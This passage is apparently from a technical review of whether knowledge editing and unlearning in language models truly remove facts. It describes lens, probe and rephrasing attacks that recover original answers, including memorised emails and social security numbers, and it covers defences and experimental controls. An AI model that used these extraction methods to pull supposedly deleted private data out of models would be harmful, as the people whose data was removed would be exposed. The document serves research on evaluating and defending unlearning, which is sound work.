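Results for other models also vary. With Error Injection on CounterFact, Head Projection succeeded for 99.7% of facts in GPT-2 XL after ROME edits and 89.3% after MEMIT edits. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it succeeded for 64.9% after ROME edits. The paper's supplementary results for Error Injection list the same four figures (rephrasing success, two measures of damage, and the rewrite score) for Llama-2 and a fine-tuned GPT-J, which is probably a copying error. The attack rates differ between the two rows, but replicating the Error Injection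 experiments would still be valuable because some of their results are so extreme.

The evidence so far suggests that editing a model to give a false answer can leave the original answer almost fully readable, and that it usually does for GPT models on CounterFact. ROME produced 21% on a different dataset with the same model, so the 99% figure is not a general rate for ROME.

### Training the edit to hide the answer

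If the original answer stays in the middle layers because the editing objective leaves them out, the obvious remedy is to include them. Patil and colleagues designed two objectives that do this and applied them to layers 8 to 9 and 16 to 28 of GPT-J. These cover the layers the attacks use and continue to the output.

The Head Projection defence penalises the original answer whenever it comes close to the top k tokens. At each layer its loss is

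max(0, p_l(o) − p_l^(k) + m)

where p_l(o) is the original answer's probability under the lens, p_l^(k) is the probability of the token in kth place, and m is a safety margin. The loss reaches zero when the original answer is at least m below the kth token.

The Max-Entropy defence instead maximises the entropy of the lens's distribution at each layer, −Σ p_l(t) log p_l(t), where the sum runs over all tokens t. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which would give an attacker no reason to prefer Paris.

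Both objectives remove an answer without supplying a new one, so their results don't show how well an editor could hide Paris while also making the model answer Berlin. The table gives success rates for all three attacks, in percent, again with a budget of 20.

| Defence | Editor | Dataset | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head Projection | ROME | CounterFact | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
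| Head Projection | ROME | zsRE | 31.3 | 56.8 | 18.5 |
| Head Projection | MEMIT | CounterFact | 19.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Head Projection | MEMIT | zsRE | 53.5 | 72.5 | 28.2 |
| Max-Entropy | ROME | CounterFact | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| Max-Entropy | ROME | zsRE | 2.9 | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| Max-Entropy | MEMIT | CounterFact | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 |
| Max-Entropy | MEMIT | zsRE | 39.9 | 38.1 | 29.7 |

With ROME, the Max-Entropy defence cut the success rate of both lens attacks to below 3% on both datasets, even though it wasn't specifically designed to stop one of them, the Probability Delta attack. It helped much less with MEMIT, where at least one fact in three remained readable.

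The Head Projection defence worked mainly against the attack it was modelled on. On CounterFact with ROME, it reduced that attack's success rate to 4.4%, but the Probability Delta attack still succeeded for 20.3% of facts. This is probably because an answer can stay just outside the top k tokens while its probability still rises and falls sharply. The Max-Entropy defence had the same weakness in GPT-2 XL, where Head Projection succeeded for only 6.3% of facts but Probability Delta succeeded for 41.4%, about as often as after Fact Erasure.

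Rephrased questions are the more serious problem. On CounterFact, 20 samples spread over four rewordings still included the original answer for 27.9% of facts, after the combination of ROME and Max-Entropy that had almost defeated the lens attacks. With the plain Empty Response objective the rate was 29.0%, so clearing the answer from the middle layers made practically no difference. (In the GPT-J model that fine-tuning had failed to change, rephrasing succeeded for 75.8% of facts, so edits do carry over to many rewordings.)

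Some of these successes may be lucky guesses among the 20 samples. In the other cases, the edited model must still hold the information, so the Max-Entropy defence suppressed the answer on the edit prompt without erasing it. This fits the update formula, since a prompt whose key overlaps only partly with the edited key receives only part of the change.

Patil and colleagues then added paraphrases of each question to the editing objective. This stopped those exact paraphrases from recovering the old answer, but new ones worked as well as before. A more aggressive edit made rephrasing less effective, but it lowered accuracy on closely related facts by 27.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the standard edit.

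*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) tested both defences on the kind of information people might want to delete. It used email addresses that GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 had memorised, and made-up social security numbers that the researchers had trained the models to repeat. They also adapted MEMIT to lower the probability of the secret tokens. Their lens attack was stricter than Patil's because it searched every layer and considered the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens at each.

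Their score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far down the ranking an attacker would have to go at the most revealing layer, so a higher score is safer. On the emails in GPT-J, the adapted MEMIT scored 79.6 and the Head Projection defence 82.6, but Max-Entropy, which had worked best in the earlier experiments, scored only 35.0.

This reversal is weaker evidence about hidden states than it seems, because Max-Entropy scored 34.6 at the output alone, almost the same as its score across all layers. It had failed to push the email addresses far down the final ranking, so an attacker would gain little from reading the hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues also deleted 50 addresses at once, whereas Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, and Max-Entropy may not work well on batches.

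The adapted MEMIT gives clearer evidence that original knowledge remains in the hidden states. It scored 88.2 at the output but 79.6 across all layers, so some addresses were easier to find in a middle layer than at the output. The same was true of REVS, which Ashuach and colleagues designed to lower the rank of secret tokens by editing individual columns of MLP matrices. REVS scored 97.2 at the output and 81.1 across all layers.

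### Probes after edits to different components

A trained probe can find answers that the logit lens misses. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) used probes to compare edits to different parts of a model.

Their probing experiment used facts about athletes, each of whom plays basketball, baseball or football. In each of three models (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B), they chose 16 or 64 athletes and trained the model to give one of the other two sports for each. They did this by fine-tuning selected components with gradient descent, not with ROME or MEMIT. The loss rewarded the false sport for the chosen athletes and correct answers for the others.

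Guo and colleagues selected the components to edit in two main ways. Output-tracing methods, such as causal tracing, pick components that strongly affect the final answer when altered. The other way was to pick the MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the athlete's representation. To find these, they trained probes on the unedited models and looked for the layers over which the probes became much better at identifying the sport. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. The selections contained the same number of parameters, so a difference in results can't arise because one edit could change more weights.

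After each edit, Guo and colleagues trained a new probe for every layer on athletes whose facts they had left alone, then applied the probes to the athletes they had edited. A probe therefore can't memorise the edited athletes' original sports. It has to learn the pattern for "basketball" from the hidden states for other players and recognise the same pattern for the edited athletes.

When the edit targeted components chosen by output tracing, the probes' accuracy at identifying the original sport peaked at almost 100% in the early layers. With attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing, accuracy stayed at 100% across many layers. When the edit targeted the fact-lookup layers, the probes identified the original sport much less often. Their accuracy for it fell toward 0 through the network, while their accuracy for the new sport rose toward 100%.

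Part of this contrast follows from where the edits were made. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods tended to select MLPs in later layers. Editing doesn't change the hidden states that come before the first edited component, so a probe on those states works exactly as well as it did on the original model. The near-perfect accuracy in early layers is therefore unsurprising.

The result for the fact-lookup layers is more informative because it shows that an edit can change what later layers receive. After such an edit, the model's hidden states for a basketball player start to resemble those for a baseball player, for example, early in the computation. The model then gives the new answer without overriding the old one just before the output.

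With three sports to choose from, a probe should be right about a third of the time if the hidden states carry no information about the sport. An accuracy near 0 therefore means that the probes consistently predicted the new sport. The original sport could in principle survive in another form that a probe trained on unedited athletes wouldn't recognise, so the finding is only that its usual representation is gone.

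Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edited models could easily recover the original facts. They retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited through output tracing regained up to 63% of the held-out facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the fact-lookup layers. This agrees with the probe results and suggests that the model could use the information the probes detected. On CounterFact, relearning restored no more than 7% of the original answers, whichever components had been edited, so the test didn't distinguish between the edits.

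The advantage of editing the fact-lookup layers was also less clear in Gemma-2-9B, where edits to randomly chosen MLPs, to all MLPs, or to the whole model did about as well on the probe test. The probes covered only one relation, with three possible answers. Guo and colleagues couldn't repeat the analysis on CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn.

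Patil and colleagues could still read many original answers after ROME and MEMIT edits, even though these methods edit early-to-middle MLP layers at a similar depth to the fine-tuning in Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B and GPT-J both have 28 layers, and MEMIT's layers 5 to 7 in GPT-J overlap with the fact-lookup layers in Gemma-7B. One likely reason is that the updates differ in size and aim. Fine-tuning could change every weight in several MLPs and used many athletes at once, whereas ROME makes a rank-one change to one matrix for one subject. The models, facts and readouts also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the cause.

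No study seems to have applied probes to ROME or MEMIT edits across many relations, though one would help answer this question. Ashuach and colleagues list probe-based tests of what remains after unlearning as future work. The nearest recent result comes from a different kind of model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that simple linear probes could recover close to the original accuracy from classifiers that had supposedly unlearned some of their training data.

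Recent papers on editing mostly use the logit lens to follow the new answer. *STEAM* (2025) found that the new answer's probability rises sharply from the middle layers onward, whereas the probability of a fact the model learned in the usual way grows gradually. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tracked the new answer to the first step of two-step questions, and its editing method raised that answer's median rank at the final layer from 1,072 to 34. Neither result shows whether the original answer fell in probability or rank as the new one rose.

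An exception is *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which used the lens to follow the original answer through MEMIT-edited versions of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3. It found that the answer loses support in the later layers.

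## How much does a decodable answer prove?

A lens or probe can find Paris in an edited model's hidden state even if the model can't use it or, in some cases, doesn't hold the fact. Paris could be on a candidate list because it is a common answer, or a probe could have learned where the Eiffel Tower is from its own training labels. Researchers have developed controls for these errors, mostly in work on unedited models.

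### Guessing from the relation

A model can give likely answers to a question high scores even if it stores no information about the question's subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified attention heads that attend to the words for the relation and promote many answers that fit it. On a prompt ending in "plays the sport of", such a head raises the scores of several sports. A list of 20 candidate tokens can therefore include the original answer just because it is common for that relation.

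Even one guess per question can score fairly well. Always naming the most common object for each relation scores 22.0% on a standard benchmark of facts, according to *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019). Names also give clues, since a person with an Italian-sounding name is more likely to have been born in Rome. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) found that a simple statistical model did better than always choosing the most common answer, though it learned only how words in a subject's name tend to go with certain answers.

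Correcting for guessing is easy if the guessing rate is known. Suppose that a share r of the original answers remains in the model and always appears on the candidate list. The other answers appear at the rate g at which a model that never knew the facts would list them. The overall hit rate is then h = r + (1 − r)g, so

r = (h − g) / (1 − g)

The attacks described earlier recovered up to 38% of CounterFact answers after ROME edits toward "dummy". If g were 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, r would be (0.38 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 11%. With 587 facts, sampling error in the hit rate alone would put r anywhere from roughly 6% to 17%. If g were 10%, r would be 31%. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses an equivalent formula, one minus the ratio of a probe's error to a control's error.

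The 38% figure is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of g, which Patil and colleagues' main results don't include. GPT-J answered 34% of the single-token CounterFact facts correctly, and some of those answers may have been guesses based on the relation. Since the attacks used only the facts GPT-J answered correctly, g could be higher for them than for the whole dataset. Guessing matters much less for the 99% result after edits that inserted a false answer, because r would still be almost 99% if g were 30%.

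One way to estimate g is to hide the subject. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) did this with models that fill in blanks and found that, for many relations, the rest of the prompt largely determined the prediction. For GPT-J, a researcher could replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The building" and run the same attack, but the estimate would miss any clues in the name.

A model that has never seen the facts is a better baseline. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about invented authors, leaving some authors out. When given questions about the omitted authors and the preceding words of each answer, the model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. Much of each answer is stock phrasing, so the model's accuracy on names and places is probably lower.

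### What a lens can misread

Belrose and colleagues describe two reasons why the logit lens can misread a middle layer. The later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out. The directions that carry a given piece of information can also change from layer to layer.

These errors can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average predictions of the logit lens differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. If a lens is biased toward some tokens, it could rank a common city near the top for many landmarks, whether or not the model links them to that city.

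The matrix and offset that the tuned lens adds at each layer correct for both problems:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The offset b_l approximates the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix A_l maps the directions used at layer *l* to those used at the final layer. The lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks.

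Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They removed individual directions from hidden states in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and measured how much the lens's output and the model's output each changed. Across directions, the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.89.

To compare a model before and after an edit, a researcher could train the tuned lens on the unedited model and use it on both versions, so that differences in lens training couldn't affect the comparison. There is some evidence that this would work, since a lens trained on LLaMA-13B performed almost as well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of the same model, as one trained on Vicuna itself. A single ROME edit changes far fewer weights than fine-tuning does, but the lens might not transfer as well after thousands of edits.

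The tuned lens has a serious disadvantage for finding an original answer, because it learns to predict the final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compared lenses on prompts where the model has to work out an unstated intermediate concept, such as identifying Mars before answering "red". On that prompt, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both showed Mars in some middle layers, whereas the tuned lens put "red" first from layer 38 onward. Over six sets of prompts, the tuned lens was the worst of the three at recovering such concepts. In an edited model, it might show the new answer, Berlin, at layers where the original answer, Paris, is still present.

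The Jacobian lens did best in these tests. On multi-step questions, removing the directions it identified also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those identified by the other lenses. However, it relies on an average over many contexts, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that such an average need not behave like any individual context. The lens's readouts were also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

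All three lenses rank single tokens, which limits the answers they can find. When a model was considering blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black". An answer like "New York" would be even harder to identify, because "New" could also begin "New Delhi". Patil and colleagues avoided this problem by using only single-token answers, so their recovery rates may not apply to longer ones. Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which averages hidden states from passages leading up to a given word or phrase. It could detect "blackmail" as a whole word, but it shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

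### When the probe learns the answers

A probe learns from labelled examples, so high accuracy may reflect what it memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, the probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

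They tested probes that identified parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The MLP probe's accuracy on the real labels is nearly useless as evidence about ELMo, because the same probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

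Memorised labels help a probe only when the same words appear in training and testing. For facts, the simplest remedy is to test the probe on subjects it didn't train on, as Guo and colleagues did with their athletes. The probe could still use clues in a new subject's name, such as the French words in "Notre-Dame", so this test still needs a guessing baseline.

Random labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would help a model solve a problem. States from earlier in the chain helped more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. A study of edited landmarks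 could shuffle the original cities among landmarks in the same country. A probe that did no better on the real cities than on the shuffled ones would have detected only the country.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a hidden state may contain the information a probe needs to learn random labels, such as the identity of the word. So if a probe performs well on a control task, the experiment can't rule out that the real result came from memorisation, but it doesn't prove it either.

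### Testing whether the model uses the information

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for some property, removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered states. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, since any large change to a hidden state might do damage.

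They applied the method to the last hidden layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. In the results below, the input words were visible to the model, and it predicted them with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
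| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. But removing this information didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. BERT seems not to have needed the information at that point, though it may have used it in earlier layers.

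The removal procedure is imperfect. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with the original method. This did not happen with either of two more precise methods.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for information closer to factual knowledge. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a probe that detects whether a statement is true in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many simpler features, to compare the features most aligned with the probe with those that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features were the same. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, a result from one of the larger sets. Over five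 repetitions with smaller sets, it changed 10.5% on average, compared with 5.9% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1.0% for random ones.

A probe's training can affect whether it finds directions the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary linear probes on a toy transformer decoded their target accurately, but intervening on the probes' directions didn't have the expected effect on the model. Penalizing large probe weights mostly fixed this if the penalty's strength was chosen by testing interventions instead of accuracy.

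Amnesic probing would need some changes for an edited model. If the model already answers Berlin, removing information about Paris can't lower its accuracy on the original fact. A better test would be whether the removal lowers Paris's output logit, both on the edit prompt and on paraphrases where the original answer sometimes returns. The intervention should also leave Berlin's direction unchanged, because removing all information about cities would damage both answers.

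Activation patching is the main alternative. It copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing is one version. Researchers can also copy states between two models with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues copied single hidden states from a model that had learned about all the invented authors into the one that had never seen some of them. The receiving model's accuracy on the missing answers rose from 61% to 100%. It had never learned those facts, so the copied state must have supplied them.

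Copying the state after the last layer practically copies the prediction itself, so the 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The earliest layer at which copying works is more informative, and Kim and colleagues found that it varied widely between inputs. A researcher who patches only one layer could therefore miss an answer that forms later.

### When nothing can be decoded

An answer can also remain in the hidden states when one method can't find it, as the difference between the two lens attacks on zsRE showed. An edit may move information to directions that an existing lens or probe doesn't read, or turn it into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

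A model's failure to output an answer is also unreliable evidence that the model lacks it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model internally identified the right answer perfectly but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling. That model had not been edited, so a gap between what a model holds and what it outputs doesn't by itself show that an edit caused the gap.

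In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used retraining to check whether a model still held facts that it no longer gave in its answers. They applied methods meant to make the model forget a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on some of those facts and tested it on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. This recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. Since the retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, most of them must have remained in the weights.

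### A sound test

A convincing test would compare models that differ in whether they ever learned the fact. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) develop a similar test for unlearning. They use a full model that learned a set of facts, one that never learned them, and one that learned them and then went through unlearning.

One test copies a hidden state from a model that was never taught the fact into the full model and measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. This drop, Δ₁, shows how much the full model depends on that layer for the fact. The test then copies in the state from the unlearned model and measures the drop again, as Δ₂. The ratio Δ₂/Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1, estimates how much of the information unlearning removed from that layer. For example, if Δ₁ is 2.0 and Δ₂ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.25, and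 most of the information is still there. The final score averages the ratios across layers, giving more weight to layers with a larger Δ₁ and ignoring those where Δ₁ is close to zero.

Lee and colleagues tested their score on 30 small Llama models that had learned the facts and 30 that hadn't. Given one model of each kind, the score would rank the pair correctly 97.1% of the time. A logit-lens score that also used the never-taught model for comparison reached 92.7%, so a lens can be quite reliable with a good baseline. In some cases, though, the unlearning had shifted the hidden states so that methods that only read them gave misleading results, while patching still detected the knowledge. The eight unlearning methods in the study didn't include ROME or MEMIT.

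Adapting this design to factual editing requires one more control, which is to give the never-taught model the same edit. An edit toward Berlin might promote European cities in general, including Paris, even in a model that had never learned where the tower was. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) shows why such controls matter in a search for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model. Two results looked like successful detections when the fine-tuned model was compared only with the original, but a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed that both were false.

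The following figures are invented to show how the comparison might work. Each is the share of facts for which a lens attack finds the original answer. The attack is the same for every figure, with its layers and list length fixed in advance.

| Model | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the facts | 96% | 60% |
| Never learned the facts | 30% | 40% |

The 60% hit rate includes many lucky guesses. With a guessing rate of 40%, and if answers that survive the edit are as easy to read as they were before it, the share that survives is (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.96 − 0.40), or about 36%. Using the unedited control's 30% as the guessing rate would give 45%.

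The researcher should then intervene on the hidden states. They could copy states from both edited models into the unedited never-taught model and compare how much each raises the original answer's logit relative to similar answers, such as Rome and Madrid. Checking only the top answer could miss the original knowledge, since a state that carries both Paris and a stronger signal for Berlin would still produce Berlin. If the state from the model that once knew the fact raises Paris's logit more than the other state does, it contains information that a model can use. Removing that information from the edited model that once knew the fact would then test whether it still affects that model's own output.

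The hardest part is getting a model that never learned the fact. It is hard to retrain GPT-J on text that never mentions where the Eiffel Tower is, so researchers usually teach models invented facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that information learned this way may be easier to remove than information from the original training. A test on invented facts could therefore underestimate how much of an ordinary fact survives an edit.

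## How does the new answer win at the output?

After a CounterFact edit, the lens attacks usually found the original answer in GPT-J's middle layers, although the model output the new one. A common explanation is that an edit leaves the old fact in place and overrides it late in the computation. However, the edited weights are in earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers (numbered here from 0), ROME changes layer 17 and MEMIT changes layers 13 to 17. The explanation therefore has to show how a change in these layers causes the new answer to override the old one in later layers.

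### The route from the edited layer to the output

ROME and MEMIT write the signal for Berlin at the subject's last token, "Tower". Only attention heads can carry it from there to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. (The model also applies the edited matrix at the last position, but the key there usually overlaps little with the subject's key.) So whenever such an edit succeeds, the outputs of later attention layers must change.

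Geva and colleagues had found that ordinary recall follows the same route. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found much the same route in GPT-2 models edited with ROME. The new answer appeared at the edited layer, and "mover" heads, which attend from the last token to the subject, then carried it to the end of the prompt. A strong attention output for the new answer therefore does not by itself indicate an unusual mechanism.

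Because the residual stream is a sum, it is possible to work out what each layer adds to the contest. Let u_B and u_P be the rows of the output matrix for Berlin and Paris. If we ignore the final normalisation, Berlin's lead at the last position is

z_B − z_P = (u_B − u_P) · (h⁰ + Σ a^l + Σ m^l)

where h⁰ is the initial vector and the sums run over the attention and MLP outputs of all layers.

One attention head contributes the following to Berlin's logit:

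Σ_i α_i (u_B · M x_i)

Here x_i is the hidden state the head reads at token i, α_i is the attention weight it gives that token, and M is the matrix that turns the hidden state into an output. An edit changes x_i at "Tower", which can raise the contribution in two ways. The head may attend to "Tower" more, raising α_i, or it may attend as before but copy a vector that points more strongly toward Berlin. Researchers have called both "over-attention", but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

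### What each component adds

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Ali Holmov and colleagues, May 2026) makes the strongest claim about over-attention. Holmov and colleagues argue that edits succeed by amplifying a signal that later attention layers favour, which suppresses the original fact without erasing it. To test this, they used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs added to an answer's logit, averaged over 1,000 facts.

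In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added 4.55 to the logit, 35 times the baseline of 0.13. With all other logits fixed, an extra 4.55 multiplies a token's odds by about 95. Attention contributions spiked in the layers that followed. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply at layers 19 to 21, and MLP contributions rose just after. MEMIT made smaller changes at each edited layer and produced similar attention spikes in later layers.

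Apart from that late rise in LLaMA-3.2, the MLPs after the edited layer made broadly similar contributions to the original and new answers. Holmov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that those MLPs continue to process the original knowledge. But the MLPs could also now support Berlin about as much as they supported Paris before the edit. Tracking support for Paris in the edited model can distinguish these explanations. The paper does this for MEMIT, and as noted earlier, the edited MLP layers of GPT-2 XL supported the original answer more after the edit than before. This is evidence against erasure in those layers, but weaker evidence about the layers after them.

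Another problem with the LLaMA-3.2 results is how low the output probabilities are. The model's average probability for the original answer was 0.0025% before editing, and for the new answer it was only 0.020% after ROME edits and 0.012% after MEMIT edits. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) reports an average of 49% for facts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 knew, and 75% to 99% for edited facts, depending on the editor. The difference in model size can hardly explain such a gap. One possible cause is that the measurement used the wrong token, since tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front. In that case, the spike at layers 19 to 21 would be for a token that the model almost never outputs.

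The GPT-2 XL figures are more plausible, at 4.5% for the original answer before editing and 86.6% for the new answer after ROME. But Gupta and colleagues found an average of 39% for facts that GPT-2 XL had learned, so the 1,000 facts probably include many that it never learned well.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues then asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ, and multiplied the two entry by entry to get Ŵ ⊙ K. A one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations, applying it to each fact's edited matrix in turn.

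The training loss has three parts:

- **Restoration** compares the two answers: L_r = −[log P(o | x) − log P(o\* | x)], where x is the prompt. The target is −3 or lower, which makes the original answer at least 20 times as probable as the new one.
- **Sparsity**, L_s, is the share of weights the mask deletes. The target is at most 10%.
- **Preservation**, L_KL, is the KL divergence between the outputs of the unedited model and the masked one.

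The full loss is

L = β L_KL + max(0, L_s − 0.10) + max(0, L_r + 3)

so the last two terms vanish once the mask meets their targets. During training, the mask's entries can take any value between 0 and 1, and a threshold then turns them into zeros and ones.

The table shows the results in percent. "Original preferred" means the masked model gave the original answer a higher probability than the new one. The last column is the share of unseen edits for which the masked model's top token matched the unedited model's. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts at once and masked only one of the edited layers.

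| Editor | Model | Weights deleted in masked layer | Original preferred, training edits | Original preferred, unseen edits | Same top token, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 |

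Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases, and in under 2% for five of the six combinations.

This is good evidence that the original knowledge remains in the edited model. The mask wasn't trained on the unseen facts, so it can't have supplied their answers. The LLaMA-3.2 reversals are also more credible given the top-token results, which don't depend on the tiny probabilities described above. The top-token match with the unedited model rose from 0.5% after ROME edits to 72% with the mask.

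Unedited GPT-J preferred the false answer for about 16% of CounterFact facts, so even perfect restoration would score only about 84% there. The paper gives no such ceiling for its own models, but 82% in GPT-2 XL may be close to it. The floor is also well above zero, because a mask that removed the new answer's advantage and restored nothing might still leave the original ahead about half the time.

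That floor matters most for relations the mask didn't train on. In a test on 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations, the original answer won in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL but only 59% in LLaMA-3.2. The GPT-2 XL mask therefore seems to act on something ROME edits have in common. The LLaMA-3.2 result is much weaker evidence, because 59% is not far above what a mask might achieve just by weakening the new answer.

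It is also unclear what the mask removes. Deleting a weight removes both the edit's change and the value learned in the original training. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most. Holmov and colleagues also tried simpler rules for choosing weights. When they chose the largest weights in the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their pre-edit values. Deletion can therefore do more than remove the edit, and the mask may work partly by weakening the layer's influence. Damage to the model was limited, though. In GPT-2 XL, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits, and the mask brought it down to 25.7.

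The mask removed the spike at the edited layer of GPT-2 XL and reduced later attention contributions, but had little effect on later MLP contributions. Any method that weakens the signal at its source should do the same, because the attention heads then have less to copy, so this result doesn't show that the mask targets attention specifically.

### Does an edit need over-attention?

Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits could succeed without the masked weights by keeping the mask active while ROME made new edits. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary for edits to succeed.

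That conclusion is too strong. More than a third of the edits still worked, and the experiment blocked weights in an MLP, not attention. It also blocked them in only one layer, whereas Hase and colleagues had shown that ROME can edit GPT-J successfully at almost any layer. Finally, the experiment didn't include a random mask of the same size for comparison, so some of the drop could come from losing a tenth of the matrix. It does show that ROME often fails to work around this mask at its usual layer.

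A more direct test would limit attention without changing the weights. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this while studying a side effect of editing. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may answer "New York" when asked about the tower's colour, or about the location of another landmark if the prompt also mentions the tower. On questions about other attributes of the edited subject, GPT-J preferred the true answer in 79.7% of cases before editing with ROME and 11.9% after.

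They traced much of this damage to attention weights. The more the last token's attention weights changed after an edit, the more probable the new answer became where it didn't belong, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on two tests. The size of the edited hidden state predicted this less well, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31. Restoring the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the misplaced new answer by 54.0% on one test and 89.6% on the other.

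Their remedy adds a penalty to the search for the new value vector. It applies to any head whose attention to the subject exceeds the highest attention that any head in the same layer gave it before the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Test | ROME | ROME with the attention penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred on the edit prompt | 99.88 | 99.76 |
| New answer preferred on paraphrases | 99.58 | 96.36 |
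| True answer preferred for the subject's other attributes | 11.94 | 27.75 |
| True answer preferred for similar subjects, after a mention of the edit | 30.42 | 49.35 |

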